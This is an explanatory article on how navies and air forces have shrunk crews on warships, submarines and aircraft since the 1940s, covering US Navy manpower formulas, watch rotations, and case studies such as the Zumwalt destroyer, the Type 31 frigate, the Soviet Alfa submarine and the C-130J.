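# Shrinking Crews on Warships, Submarines and Military Aircraft: Automation, Remote Operation and Safety

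## What a military crew does and how its size is set

A military crew is the group of people who operate a warship, submarine or aircraft. Since the 1940s, armed forces have put fewer people aboard many of these craft. Machines have taken over some tasks (automation), using either fixed rules or models learned from data. People do other tasks from elsewhere over a communications link (remote operation). A craft with nobody aboard is uncrewed, though people elsewhere may still steer, monitor and repair it. Smaller crews cost less and expose fewer people to attack, but they leave fewer people to fight a fire. Their effect on safety is hard to measure because a navy that cuts a crew usually changes its equipment, watch schedule and training around the same time.

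Crew size is the number of people a craft carries to operate it. Counts for the same ship can differ by dozens because some include helicopter detachments, command staffs or troops who also live aboard. For example, the US Navy's T-AKE cargo ship had a planned crew of 172 in *Military Personnel* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That figure includes an aviation detachment of 36 sailors, without which the crew is 136.

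### The work aboard

Most of the detail below comes from American surface ships, because the US Navy has used a written method for setting their crew sizes since the late 1960s. *Inside the Black Box* (Moore, Hattiangadi and colleagues, 2002), a study from the research organisation CNA, examined that method in detail. It put the total weekly work on 307 active ships at just over nine million person-hours.

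| Work | Person-hours a week | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Standing watch | 3,429,104 | 38% |
| Cooking, administration, medical care, stores and other support | 1,961,703 | 22% |
| Cleaning and painting | 551,005 | 6% |
| Preventive maintenance | 360,485 | 4% |
| Repairs | 265,400 | 3% |
| Work for other vessels (submarine tenders only) | 69,589 | 1% |
| Allowances for delay, fatigue and fetching tools | 710,134 | 8% |
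| Training | 873,187 | 10% |
| Inspections, sick call, ceremonies and the like | 873,187 | 10% |

A watch is a shift at a post that someone must staff around the clock, such as steering or engine control. Damage control means fighting fire and flooding and restoring power after an accident or a hit. It has no row of its own. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Total Force Manpower Policies and Procedures* (2011) lists repair parties among the watch stations and puts damage-control drills under training. There is also no row for a reserve to replace the dead and wounded, so the replacements have to come from sailors who are aboard for some other reason.

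Aircraft crews are sized differently. Nobody is relieved during a short flight, so the number of people aboard depends on how many seats have a job assigned to them. The US Navy staffs a whole squadron according to the number of aircraft, the hours they fly, the number of aviators per seat and the maintenance hours needed for each flying hour. Removing a seat therefore reduces the number of aviators needed but leaves the number of mechanics mostly unchanged.

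### Why a fire takes more people than a quiet passage

On an ordinary passage, a ship needs a bridge team, an engine-room watch and a few others, while the rest of the crew can sleep, eat, cook or repair pumps. In a serious fire, it needs people to handle hoses, cool the surrounding compartments, pump out the firefighting water, carry the injured and rig emergency power, all in the same half-hour, while someone still steers. After a hit in combat, it may also have to keep shooting. Moore and colleagues compare the ship to an electric utility, which must have enough capacity for peak demand but runs below it most of the time.

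US Navy planners work out how many people a ship needs in two states of readiness and use the larger number, which is usually the one for wartime cruising rather than battle. In Condition I, or general quarters, the crew fills every battle post and nobody rests. In Condition III, or wartime cruising, fewer posts are active, but the crew has to keep them going for weeks, so each post needs three people in rotation. A ship with 150 battle posts and 60 cruising posts would need 150 people for Condition I and 180 for Condition III, so planners would set the crew at 180.

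The two-thirds of watchstanders who are off duty at any moment are also the ship's firefighters and casualty replacements, and they are aboard because of the watch rotation. Automating one cruising post therefore removes the reason for carrying three people, each of whom would have had a job in a fire. Planners are supposed to catch this when they check the crew against Condition I, but they can only do so if their list of battle posts accurately reflects how many people a bad fire requires.

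### From hours to people

The US Navy's formula is a division. Planners take the weekly hours of work and divide by the productive hours they expect from one sailor:

people required = weekly hours of work ÷ productive hours per person per week

A post staffed around the clock takes 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week. At 67 productive hours per sailor, it needs 168 ÷ 67 = 2.51 sailors. Raising the figure to 70 hours lowers the requirement to 2.40 sailors, a reduction of about 4 percent without any new machinery. The US Navy made this change in 2002 and revised its workweek again in 2019, after criticism in GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017).

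The planners arrived at the 70 hours by starting with the 168 hours in a week and subtracting 56 for sleep, 14 for meals, 14 for personal needs and 3 for free time on Sunday. Of the 81 hours left on duty, training takes 7 and inspections and similar demands take 4. The U.S. Navy described the result as a planning guideline that captains could exceed, but warned that routinely longer hours could harm morale, retention and safety.

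A post staffed around the clock needs 2.4 people working 70 hours a week, but under a three-section watch three sailors share it, and each stands watch for 56 hours a week. That leaves each sailor 11 hours for other work in a 67-hour productive week, or 14 in a 70-hour one. Planners fill those spare hours with cooking, cleaning and repairs before they add anyone else to the crew. Moore and colleagues found that on DDG 51 destroyers watchstanding made up 35 percent of the workload but accounted for 85 percent of the positions. It accounted for 92 percent of positions on CG-47 cruisers and 61 percent on the large CVN-68 aircraft carriers.

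The 4 percent cut therefore does not fall evenly across the crew. Suppose a destroyer has 300 enlisted sailors, 255 of them (85 percent) aboard because of the watch and 45 for everything else. At 67 hours each, they supply 20,100 hours of work. At 70 hours each, 287 sailors could on paper do the same work. The watch still needs 255, so all 13 lost positions come out of the other 45. This example is simplified, since planners also keep work inside departments and trades, but the size of the cut is about right. Captain Cordle, a retired destroyer commander writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, put the real loss at roughly 12 sailors per destroyer.

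For the same reason, labour-saving equipment often reduces crews by less than its buyers hoped. If a new coating eliminates 300 hours of painting a week that watchstanders were doing in their spare hours, they have less work but the crew stays the same size. To make large cuts to a crew, a navy has to eliminate some of the watches it staffs.

Two crews of the same size can differ considerably in how tired they are if they keep different watch schedules. A US submarine crew that works six hours on and twelve off spends a third of its time on watch, as does a crew that works four on and eight off, so both schedules need three people per post. But the Naval Postgraduate School notes that only the four-and-eight schedule fits the body's 24-hour rhythm.

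Critics have faulted the method both for overstating and for understating the crews ships need. GAO suggested in 1986 that it overstated them. An advisory panel took a similar view in the 1990s in the Office of Naval Research's *Reduced Ship Manning*. It said commanders saw sailors as costing nothing, had no reason to economise on them, and let the list of required watches grow. By 2017 GAO was worried instead that the Navy was counting on more working time than sailors really had, which would make crews too small. Both criticisms can be right, because the method divides the total hours of work by the hours each person can work, and the first criticism concerns the total while the second concerns the hours per person.

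### Four ways to shrink a crew

A navy can automate tasks by, for example, using sensors to track the condition of machinery, which removes many routine checks. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system could eliminate 5 engineering positions on a CG-47 cruiser, which requires 358 sailors on average, and 12 on a large amphibious assault ship.

A navy can move a task ashore. Britain's Royal Fleet Auxiliary, which runs the Royal Navy's supply ships, saved labour by having one administrator on land do the paperwork for two or three ships. Moving a round-the-clock post ashore without sharing it between ships can take more people. By the U.S. Navy's figures, a sailor at a shore station where families may live has only 33.38 productive hours a week, so a post that takes three people at sea takes 5.03 on land.

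A service can shrink a crew by dropping a task or combining it with another. According to GAO, the US Military Sealift Command, whose supply ships have mostly civilian crews, used 9 people at each station for passing cargo between ships at sea, while the Navy used 20. The command also had sailors do their own laundry.

The Navy can also leave billets, or funded crew positions, empty. A crew can be smaller than required because the Navy funds fewer positions than its own workload studies call for, because it doesn't fill all the positions it funds, or both. GAO found that the average gap between required and actual crews grew from 8 percent in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020. The Navy had until recently compared its crews with funded positions rather than required ones, which made the gap look smaller. The percentages are probably rough, because GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) found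 the Navy's crewing data insufficiently reliable.

Only the first two of these are automation or remote operation. Dropping a task means judging that the ship can do without it, while leaving a billet empty leaves the same work to fewer people. The distinction is easy to miss because new ships tend to use several methods at once. For example, GAO reported plans for the DD(X), a destroyer the US Navy was designing in 2003, to have 20 watch stations and 60 watchstanding positions, compared with 61 and 163 on a DDG 51. Computer-based navigation and automatic fire suppression would replace some people. Staff ashore would handle pay and personnel matters. Rooms without corners would need less cleaning, and watchstanders with broader training would each cover several jobs. No ship had yet been built, and even on paper nobody could say how much of the reduction would come from automation.

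The designers also had to cut support work, from 5,500 hours a week on the older destroyer to 833. The 103 watchstanders they planned to remove would each have done about 11 hours of other work a week, and someone else would otherwise have had to take on those roughly 1,100 hours.

Comparisons between existing ships have the same problem. When the Military Sealift Command ran a supply ship of the AOE-6 class, it used 176 unlicensed crew where the Navy had used 555 enlisted sailors. Weapons and operations account for only 37 of the 379 positions cut, and most of the rest came from the deck and engineering departments. Moore and colleagues attribute much of the reduction to experience, since the civilian mariners were 46 years old on average and the Navy's sailors 28. GAO checked this claim and found that the mariners were older but had about eight years of service, compared with almost nine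 for the sailors. The command also ran its engine rooms unattended and kept a smaller bridge watch. The comparison shows that a ship of this type can sail with far fewer people, but not which of these differences made that possible.

Moore and colleagues also cite an analyst, Sims, who concluded that rearranging schedules and cutting watches would reduce crew size more than installing information technology would. According to Sims, the technology could still help by giving the Navy an excuse for cuts it could have made anyway.

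### Why armed forces want fewer people aboard

GAO called the crew the largest single expense over a ship's life. Operating and support make up about 65 percent of the cost of owning a ship, and personnel make up about half of that, or roughly a third of the total. GAO calculated that crewing a destroyer with 150 sailors instead of 365 would avoid about $600 million in personnel-related costs over 35 years. That figure excludes anything a navy would pay shipyards to do the work of the missing sailors.

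A navy that doubts it can recruit enough sailors has another reason to design ships that need fewer. According to GAO, when the US Navy planned to grow from 274 ships to as many as 355, it projected that it would need more enlisted sailors every year through 2024. The shortfalls aboard existing ships suggest trouble recruiting, though they can also come from sailors leaving early or from slow assignment, and the averages do not separate these causes.

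The destroyer with 150 sailors would also put 215 fewer people in danger each time it sailed within range of an enemy. Each of the 150 might not be safer, though, since they would have less help saving the ship if it were damaged.

The last motive is endurance. People need rest and food, and the U.S. Navy's planners count 87 of a sailor's 168 weekly hours as unavailable for duty. That is why a post takes three people, who all need bunks, a galley and regular deliveries of food. An uncrewed craft can use that space for fuel. It still has to return when it needs more fuel or when something breaks, since nobody is aboard to fix it.

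### Who acts, the person or the machine

When a machine takes over part of a crew's work, the navy has to decide what the remaining people will do. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. For example, if sensors detected a fire in a ship's pump room, the system would release water mist only after a sailor pressed a button. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In the same fire, it would release the mist immediately, and the sailor could shut it off on learning that a shipmate was still inside.

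Crew size depends partly on whether an automated system must wait for a person's approval or can act while a person supervises. If it may need approval at any hour, somebody must always be at the console, which at sea takes three people working in shifts. A sailor who only supervises can perhaps watch the pumps, generators and fire alarms together, but the saving depends on that sailor noticing when one of them goes wrong.

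The difficulty here is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Researchers have studied it in laboratory experiments. On a ship, an officer might hold course because the automatic radar plot shows clear water ahead, even though the lookout has just reported a light on the bow. The Office of Naval Research's panel thought the law protected the lookout's post, but found no other legal obstacle to cutting a crew.

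## Crew sizes on warships and submarines since the 1940s

Warships carry far fewer people for their size than they did in the 1940s, but much of the change comes from larger ships rather than smaller crews. According to *Reduced Manning*, an undated article on the military reference site GlobalSecurity, the US Navy's Forrest Sherman destroyers of the 1950s weighed 4,200 tons and carried 337 people. The US Navy's July 2026 fact sheet *Destroyers (DDG 51)* lists a crew of 329 for the Flight IIA Arleigh Burke destroyer, which weighs more than twice as much. Crew per 1,000 tons fell by 55 percent between the two classes, while the crew itself fell by 2 percent.

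The other American figures in the table below come mainly from U.S. Navy fact sheets, including *Destroyers* (2004) and *Destroyers (DDG 1000)* (2023), and from the builder Lockheed Martin's page *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*. Two British crew sizes come from *From UMS to Full Autonomy* (Johnson and Howard, 2024), a paper by two employees of the shipbuilder Babcock. Rows marked "commonly cited" give approximate figures that are widely repeated but do not come from a navy document. A core crew is the people who run the ship, excluding the helicopter detachment and visiting specialists.

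| Class | Entered service | Tons, full load | Crew | Crew per 1,000 tons | Crew figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher destroyer, US | 1940s | about 2,500 | about 300 | 120 | commonly cited |
| Forrest Sherman destroyer, US | 1950s | 4,200 | 337 | 80 | *Reduced Manning* |
| Leander frigate, UK | 1960s | about 2,500 | about 260 | 104 | Johnson and Howard |
| Spruance destroyer, US | 1970s | 8,040 | 382 | 48 | U.S. Navy |
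| Perry frigate, US | 1970s | 4,100 | 215 | 52 | U.S. Navy |
| Nimitz carrier, US | 1970s | 97,000 | about 5,200 with air wing | 54 | U.S. Navy |
| Type 23 frigate, UK | 1990s | about 4,900 | 174 | 36 | Johnson and Howard |
| Arleigh Burke Flight IIA, US | 2000s | 9,200 | 329 | 36 | U.S. Navy |
| Littoral Combat Ship (Freedom type), US | 2000s | 3,450 | 50 core | 14 | Lockheed Martin |
| Zumwalt destroyer, US | 2010s | 15,995 | 197 | 12 | U.S. Navy |
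| Ford carrier, US | 2010s | about 100,000 | 4,535 with air wing | 45 | *Reduced Manning* |
| F125 frigate, Germany | 2010s | about 7,200 | about 120 core | 17 | commonly cited |
| Mogami frigate, Japan | 2020s | about 5,500 | about 90 | 16 | commonly cited |
| Arleigh Burke Flight III, US | 2020s | 9,700 | 359 | 37 | U.S. Navy |
| Type 31 frigate, UK | under construction | 7,000 | about 105 core | 15 | commonly cited |

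Some of these crews did shrink. A Zumwalt carries 40 percent fewer people than an Arleigh Burke Flight IIA, though it is about 70 percent heavier. The Littoral Combat Ship, a fast ship for coastal waters, has a crew less than a quarter the size of a Perry frigate's, but it does a narrower job, carrying equipment for one kind of mission at a time, such as clearing mines or hunting submarines.

The newest German, Japanese and British frigates carry about 15 to 17 people per 1,000 tons, less than half the figure for a Type 23. Germany planned the F125 for long deployments far from home, with whole crews flying out to relieve each other. In August 2025, Australia chose an enlarged Mogami to replace its Anzac frigates. Published crew figures for the larger ship are also around 90, roughly half an Anzac's crew.

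### Problems with comparing the numbers

Published crew figures for the same class can differ by more than half. For the Perry frigates, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Oliver Hazard Perry (FFG-7)* gives 182 for the first ship, the Federation of American Scientists gives about 194 for the class, the Navy gives 215 and the broadcaster PBS gives 300. Some of the difference may reflect real growth in crew size, since the first ship displaced 3,600 tons and later ones 4,100. None of the four sources states whether its figure includes the helicopter detachment.

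Crew figures for the Zumwalt also conflict. Smith (2020), its programme manager, gave a crew of 178 plus an aviation detachment of 28, or 206 in total. The Navy gives a "standard crew size" of 197, which matches neither number. Weights are less uncertain, because long tons and metric tonnes differ by under 2 percent. But the Navy's page on the Nimitz carriers converts 97,000 tons as if they were American short tons. If they are, the ship is about a tenth lighter than the table lists.

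Planned crews tend to be smaller than actual ones. The designers of the Spruance class planned for roughly 225 people per ship after analysing its watches and maintenance. According to *Reduced Manning*, the Navy then decided the ship needed more weapons and added them, and found that maintenance and training took more people than the analysis had allowed for. The actual crew was 325 to 350, and by 2004 the Navy listed it as 382. Comparing the 1970s plan with an older destroyer's actual crew would have shown a large saving that the Navy did not achieve.

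In 2010 the Navy began a mid-life upgrade of its older Arleigh Burke destroyers that was meant to cut each crew by about 100 people, to 240. The crew is still about 314, according to *DDG 51 Arleigh Burke Class Destroyers*, a fact sheet from NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships. The newest version, Flight III, has the largest crew, with 30 more people than Flight IIA (9 officers and 21 enlisted sailors). Flight III also does more, because its new radar lets it defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles at once.

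Crews also grew on the two American classes with the boldest reductions, the Zumwalt and the Littoral Combat Ship. The trade outlet gCaptain put the Zumwalt's crew at 147 before the ship entered service. The U.S. Navy's *Littoral Combat Ship Fact Sheet* gives a typical crew of 40, while the builder gives 50. The Freedom type has beds for 98.

On aircraft carriers, the crew saving depends on how many positions are filled. *Reduced Manning* gives the Ford class 4,535 people, including its air wing and staff, against about 5,200 for a Nimitz, a cut of 13 percent. But a Nimitz usually sails with about 85 percent of its positions filled, or roughly 4,400 people. An analysis of the Ford found that leaving 15 percent of its positions empty would compromise operations. If so, the Ford needs slightly more people aboard than a Nimitz usually has. The earlier change from oil to nuclear power also made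 little difference to crew size. The U.S. Navy listed a ship's company, which excludes the air wing, of 3,150 for the oil-fired Kitty Hawk and lists 3,000 to 3,200 for a Nimitz.

Counting only the people aboard also leaves out those who work for the ship from land. The U.S. Navy groups Littoral Combat Ships in fours. Three of the ships deploy, each with two crews that swap every four or five months, and the fourth stays home for training with its own crew. With seven crews of 50 for four ships, the Navy employs about 88 sailors per ship, or 25 per 1,000 tons, compared with 14 when counting only those aboard. Contractors also do part of the maintenance, during a five-day stop every month and a 14-day stop every quarter.

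The Navy's total personnel per ship did not fall in the late twentieth century. *Reduced Manning* gives 523,937 personnel and 458 ships for 1979, or 1,144 people per ship, and 419,599 personnel and 362 ships for 1997, or 1,159 per ship. Those totals include aviators, trainers and headquarters staff, so they are a poor guide to the size of any one crew. They do suggest that crew reductions aboard ship did not shrink the Navy's workforce relative to its fleet.

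### Which posts the machines removed

*Reduced Manning* attributes the largest cuts in engine-room crew to gas turbines. A steamship needs people to tend the boilers and the pumps and burners that feed them. A gas turbine, essentially a jet engine that turns a shaft, has no boiler, and a few people can run it from a control room. The Spruance class was the US Navy's first class of large warships with gas turbines as main engines. A Spruance still had a larger crew than a Forrest Sherman, because it was nearly twice the size and carried more equipment for other people to operate and repair.

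Vertical launchers reduced the work needed to operate and maintain a warship's missiles. Older launchers had machinery that lifted each missile out of a magazine and onto a rail, and sailors spent many hours maintaining it. In a vertical launching system, which became practical in the 1980s, each missile sits in its own cell and fires from there. Most of the saving is in maintenance, which on American destroyers largely falls to watchstanders in their spare hours, so the crew shrinks by fewer people than one would expect from the hours saved.

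Sensors and remote controls let an engine room run with nobody in it. The Ford class's new reactor plant is supposed to need half as many operators as the Nimitz class's. An integrated bridge puts charts, radar plotting and steering on shared computer displays, so one officer can do what several sailors did at separate stations.

The most detailed list of posts and their replacements comes from the plans for the DD(X), which became the Zumwalt. GAO published the list in 2003, matching the watch posts on an Arleigh Burke with those planned for the DD(X). The table below groups the posts by type of work.

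| Work | Posts on Arleigh Burke | Posts planned for DD(X) | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, steering and lookouts | 12 | 3 | Integrated bridge, cameras, electronic logs and new rules on bridge crews |
| Engines, electrical power and damage-control monitoring | 9 | 1 | Sensors, automatic firefighting, spare systems, quick replacement of parts |
| Combat-system supervision and repair on watch | 8 | 1 | More reliable equipment, replacing failed parts instead of mending them |
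| Intelligence and communications | 6 | 2 | Shared displays |
| Sonar and submarine hunting | 5 | 2 | Shared displays |
| Electronic warfare, decoys and related consoles | 4 | 1 | A hull that is harder to detect, shared displays |
| Air defence | 3 | 1 | New radar, shared displays |
| Everything else | 14 | 9 | Mostly shared displays and broader training |

Many of these replacements are not automation. The radar, computer and display repairers could leave the watch because the Navy decided to swap broken parts at sea and repair them later. The ship could do without decoy operators because its shape was supposed to make decoys unnecessary. Cameras would replace all three lookouts, though a panel of the Naval Research Advisory Committee had noted in 1995 that the law requires a lookout.

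Removing watch posts alone would not have shrunk the crew enough, because some jobs need many people for a few hours. Refuelling at sea took 57 people and 228 hours of labour a week on an Arleigh Burke, while the DD(X) plan allowed 9 people and under 12 hours. The plan would also have cut the number of people needed for helicopter operations from 41 to 16, and for towing another ship from 41 to 7.

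### The goal of a 70 percent smaller crew

The US Navy required the DD(X) destroyer to have a crew of 95 to 150, which was 59 to 74 percent smaller than the crew of 365 on an Arleigh Burke destroyer. The Navy made this a key performance parameter, a requirement that can lead to a programme being restructured or cancelled if it is missed. Programme officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that an informal goal, or one set later, would have had much less effect on the design.

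They also said the goal relied on immature technology, particularly for damage control and for running the ship's computers. In November 2001 the Navy restructured the programme and raised the crew range to 125–175 for the first ships, but in its briefings it kept the original goal for a later version. The 2002 design contract set a maximum of 175.

The Navy made a large cut in crew size with the Zumwalt, but a smaller one than it had planned. The first ship entered service with 34 officers and 152 enlisted sailors, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Zumwalt (DDG 1000)* (2016), for a total of 186, about half of 365. Smith's figure of 178 without aviators is three over the relaxed maximum. The listed crew of 197 is 40 percent smaller than the Arleigh Burke's, if the comparison uses that ship's current crew of 329 instead of 365.

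*Reduced Manning* attributes the cut to automation and more support on land, mostly for maintenance that the crew would once have done, but does not separate their effects. It adds that higher maintenance costs largely cancelled the savings on personnel, and that the two classes cost about the same per ship over their lifetimes.

A comparison with civilian crews suggests that rules can affect crew size as much as machines do. DiTrapani and Keenan (2005), in *Applying Civilian Ship Manning Practice to USN Ships*, another CNA study, cite an estimate that civilian mariners could run the Navy's four command ships with 618 people instead of 1,533, excluding the command staffs. That would be a 60 percent cut without changing the ships or their engines, deeper than the Zumwalt achieved with a new design.

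DiTrapani and Keenan trace the difference to several Navy practices. The Navy requires a crew large enough to keep fighting while it puts out a fire, although for half a century its ships had in practice stopped operations until they contained the damage. It assigns two people to each speciality needed for essential equipment, and dropping the second person in some specialities would save six positions on every Arleigh Burke. It also uses ships for training, so officers learning engineering take up the time of sailors who already know it. DiTrapani and Keenan estimate that a 10 percent fall in turnover would allow the Navy to reduce crews by 1.4 percent, which is over 1,400 positions across the surface fleet.

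DiTrapani and Keenan found that the civilian crews did as well as or better than Navy crews on injuries, collisions, groundings, fires and oil spills. This is reassuring about small crews on supply ships in peacetime, but it doesn't isolate the effect of crew size, because the civilian mariners had also spent more time at sea and had better technical training. They doubted that warships could cut their crews as much as the civilian-run ships had, and recommended trying reductions on one or two ships first.

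### How Britain designed a smaller frigate crew

Johnson and Howard describe how Babcock worked out the crew for Britain's Type 31, a class of five general-purpose frigates. They write as the ship's builders and are hardly neutral, but their account is more detailed than most accounts of crew design.

The Royal Navy was short of trained people and made a small crew a requirement. Babcock could use only mature technology, because the ships were going straight into construction. More experimental systems would have needed safety evidence that the designers had no time to gather.

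The hull is based on the Danish navy's Iver Huitfeldt class, so in 2018 the designers began with the list that assigns each Danish sailor to a post. They couldn't copy it because the two navies organise people differently. In a Danish engineering department, officers lead, a few senior sailors handle mostly administration, and many junior sailors each take charge of a system such as the main engines. In the Royal Navy, a petty officer with years of service has that responsibility.

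Danish sailors can also join from a civilian job, or leave for one and come back. Johnson and Howard give the example of a recruit who has repaired truck engines for a haulage company, who may know diesels well but still needs training in firefighting and flood control. British sailors learn those skills from the start of their careers, but when an experienced one leaves, the Royal Navy can only promote a replacement from below. Johnson and Howard compare the two engineering departments by rank but redact the scale, so readers cannot tell how many people the difference in organisation adds or saves.

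The designers next made a large table by hand, with a row for each person and a column for each situation, such as cruising, battle, refuelling at sea, boarding another vessel or disaster relief. They avoided crew-sizing software because they wanted to see every assignment. The table reveals conflicts that the American division of hours can miss. For example, a junior sailor who finishes a watch at eight in the morning, after weeks of watchkeeping, may have hours left in the working week but is too tired to go straight on call for the boat that rescues people who fall overboard.

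The designers then looked for equipment that could take over some of these jobs. On older British ships, picture compilers watch the radar and classify each contact by its height, speed and identification signal. Sometimes they ask the bridge crew to look at a contact through binoculars. On the Type 31, the combat system is supposed to do this routine work under human supervisors, with cameras that give the operations room its own view in every direction. The designers took Royal Navy warfare specialists to a simulator to check that the supervisors could keep up.

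The bridge has a full copy of the engine controls. In quiet waters the crew can close the ship control centre, where engineers normally stand watch, and leave one engineer on the bridge. The others can then do maintenance during normal working hours. The crew still needs enough engineers to reopen the centre when danger rises, so the arrangement probably reduces fatigue more than it reduces crew size.

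Smaller changes reduced chores. On older ships, the whole crew lines up to pass boxes of food and spare parts aboard by hand. A Type 31 has a lifting system that brings whole pallets aboard. Its floors need no polishing, and its designers used decades of records from ships in service to choose guns and other equipment partly for their low maintenance.

Babcock also changed the Danish ship's design to meet newer British and NATO standards, adding more duplicate pipes, power lines and data cables. If a hit cuts one route, the ship can use another, so fewer sailors have to drag emergency hoses and cables past the damage. Fixed sprays and fire insulation reduce the number of people needed to fight a fire and cool the surrounding walls.

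Serving sailors then tested the plan in whole-crew exercises with many simulated incidents, emergencies and combat situations. Damage-control instructors removed people as casualties to see whether the rest could save the ship. Johnson and Howard say the tests refined the crew, but they don't report how many casualties the crew could take or which tests it failed. The first members of a real crew joined in July 2023, while their ship was under construction, and they were still adjusting the plan a year later.

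The commonly cited core crew of about 105 is 40 percent smaller than a Type 23's. It leaves out helicopter crews, boarding teams and drone operators, all of whom need beds, food and water. Johnson and Howard call the result the smallest effective crew possible for such a frigate. They also mention that separate work at Babcock has found ways to reduce it further by operating the ship differently, so the minimum depends on how the Royal Navy runs a ship as well as on the technology. They regard flooding as one of the main limits, because no robot has yet matched a trained sailor at stopping leaks in awkward places.

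### Submarines

Submarine crews are harder to compare over time because nuclear power changed both the size of the boats and the work aboard. The figures below are rounded from commonly cited ones, and displacements are for submerged boats.

| Class | Entered service | Tons submerged | Crew | Crew per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato, US | 1940s | 2,400 | 60 planned, about 80 in wartime | 25 to 33 |
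| Project 705 (Lira), Soviet Union | 1970s | 3,200 | about 30 | 9 |
| Los Angeles, US | 1970s | 6,900 | about 140 | 20 |
| Virginia, US | 2000s | 7,800 | about 135 | 17 |
| Type 212A, Germany | 2000s | 1,800 | about 28 | 16 |
| Columbia, US | under construction | 20,800 | about 155 | 7 |

Crew per 1,000 tons is a poor basis for comparison here. The Columbia has the lowest figure in the table but the largest crew, about as large as that of the Ohio class it will replace. Much of its weight is a long section of missile tubes, which adds few watch posts. Germany's Type 212A needs so few people partly because it is small and runs on a diesel engine and fuel cells, which need less monitoring than a nuclear plant.

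The Virginia class cut four posts to two by combining the steering and diving controls. On earlier American submarines, one sailor steered, another worked the fins that tilt the boat up or down, a third controlled the ballast tanks, and a diving officer supervised them. On a Virginia, a pilot and a co-pilot do all of this at a computerised station. Three people rotate through each post, so removing two posts saves six people, a small part of a crew of about 135.

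The Soviet Union went much further with Project 705, which NATO called Alfa. The designers wanted a small, very fast nuclear submarine to intercept enemy ships, and each additional person would have required a larger hull and slowed the boat. They put the controls for the reactor, steering and weapons in one central room, and the crew left most other compartments empty under way. Automatic systems handled routine adjustments that sailors made by hand on other submarines. Published accounts generally put the crew at 30 to 32, nearly all of them officers or warrant officers.

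Such a small crew could do little repair work at sea, so the navy needed specialists at the base to maintain the boats between voyages. The reactor made the work ashore much harder. Its coolant was a molten mixture of lead and bismuth that turns solid at about 125°C, so the base had to supply heat to keep the metal liquid whenever the reactor was off. The heating equipment on shore proved unreliable, so crews often kept the reactors running in port, which wore out the machinery and required people to watch it around the clock.

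The coolant on the first boat solidified in 1972 and ruined the reactor, and the submarine never returned to service. The navy built six more and withdrew most of them around 1990. The coolant caused most of this trouble, and a submarine with the same automation but an ordinary water-cooled reactor would have avoided it. The base would still have had to do the repairs that a crew of thirty could not do at sea.

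## Crew sizes on aircraft and in command posts

The B-29 bomber of the 1940s carried ten or eleven people, and the B-21, the newest American bomber, will carry two. Crews on transport and patrol aircraft have shrunk less. Most of the jobs that disappeared were those of gunners, navigators and the flight engineers who managed the engines, fuel and electrical power.

The figures below come mainly from official fact sheets: the US Air Force's *C-130 Hercules*, *C-130J Hercules* and *B-52 Stratofortress*, and *P-3C Orion* and *P-8A Poseidon* from NAVAIR, the command that buys the US Navy's aircraft. This Day in Aviation, a history website, lists the original crew of the B-52H. Stassis, writing for Military Times in 2026, gives crew sizes for the B-1B and B-2. The New England Air Museum's *Boeing B-29 Superfortress* gives a crew of 10, but 11 is also commonly cited. The table leaves out aircraft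 flown from the ground, as well as passengers and medical teams, which add five people to a typical C-130 ambulance flight.

| Aircraft | Entered service | Crew | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber | 1940s | 10 or 11 | Two pilots, bombardier, navigator, flight engineer, radio operator, radar operator, gunners |
| B-52H bomber, as built | 1960s | 6 | Two pilots, navigator, radar navigator, electronic warfare officer, gunner |
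| B-52H bomber, since October 1991 | – | 5 | The same without the gunner |
| B-1B bomber | 1980s | 4 | Two pilots, two weapon systems officers |
| B-2 bomber | 1990s | 2 | Two pilots |
| B-21 bomber | due in 2027 | 2 | Two pilots |
| C-130E and C-130H transports | 1960s and 1970s | 5 | Two pilots, navigator, flight engineer, loadmaster |
| C-130J transport | 1999 | 3 | Two pilots, loadmaster |
| P-3C patrol aircraft | 1960s | 11 | Three pilots, two naval flight officers, two flight engineers, three sensor operators, in-flight technician |
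| P-8A patrol aircraft | 2013 | 9 | Three pilots, two naval flight officers, four sensor operators |

A weapon systems officer runs a bomber's sensors and weapons, and an electronic warfare officer jams enemy radar. Naval flight officers direct the search for submarines and ships.

### The posts that disappeared

Machines took over much of the gunner's work decades before the post disappeared. On most bombers before the B-29, gunners aimed by eye and allowed for the speed and path of the attacking fighter. The B-29's computers made these corrections, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *B-29 Walk-through Fuselage*, and one gunner could fire several remote-controlled turrets at the same target. The B-52 had one gunner, whose radar tracked the attacker while a fire-control computer aimed the guns. The system "did everything but pull the trigger for you", a former gunner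 recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-52 Gunners* (2012).

The B-52 gunner's post ended in 1991 because the Air Force gave up the bomber's guns. *The last B-52 gunner* (Redman, 2017) reports that General George Butler, who commanded the bombers, told the gunners he made the decision because of the collapse of the Soviet threat and coming budget cuts. It eliminated 525 positions. The Air Force dropped the task of firing the guns rather than automating it.

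By then the guns were not much use. During the heavy bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, B-52 gunners claimed five enemy fighters, but only two were confirmed. Ground-launched missiles, which tail guns could not stop, shot down 15 of the bombers. Jamming, flares and chaff (material that confuses radar) had become the bombers' main defence, according to TWZ's *The U.S. Air Force’s Last Tail Gunner Has Retired*, and the electronic warfare officer was already aboard to run them. But the five remaining crew members lost the gunner's help with other tasks, such as helping the aircraft behind keep formation in bad weather and guiding a bomber with a broken radar to its target.

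Electronics replaced the navigator and flight engineer on the C-130 transport. The C-130J has satellite navigation, inertial navigation (which works out position from the aircraft's own movements), a moving digital map and a digital autopilot. Together these do most of what a navigator did. Digital displays let the two pilots monitor the systems the flight engineer used to look after. The U.S. Air Force attributes the smaller crew to the new electronics as a whole and does not specify which equipment replaced which crew member. The loadmaster stayed, although electronic cargo locks and computerised weight calculations now do part of that job.

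A C-130J costs $75.5 million and a C-130H $30.1 million, both in 2017 dollars. The newer aircraft also has different engines and propellers, climbs higher and flies faster, so most of the price difference may be unrelated to its having two fewer crew members.

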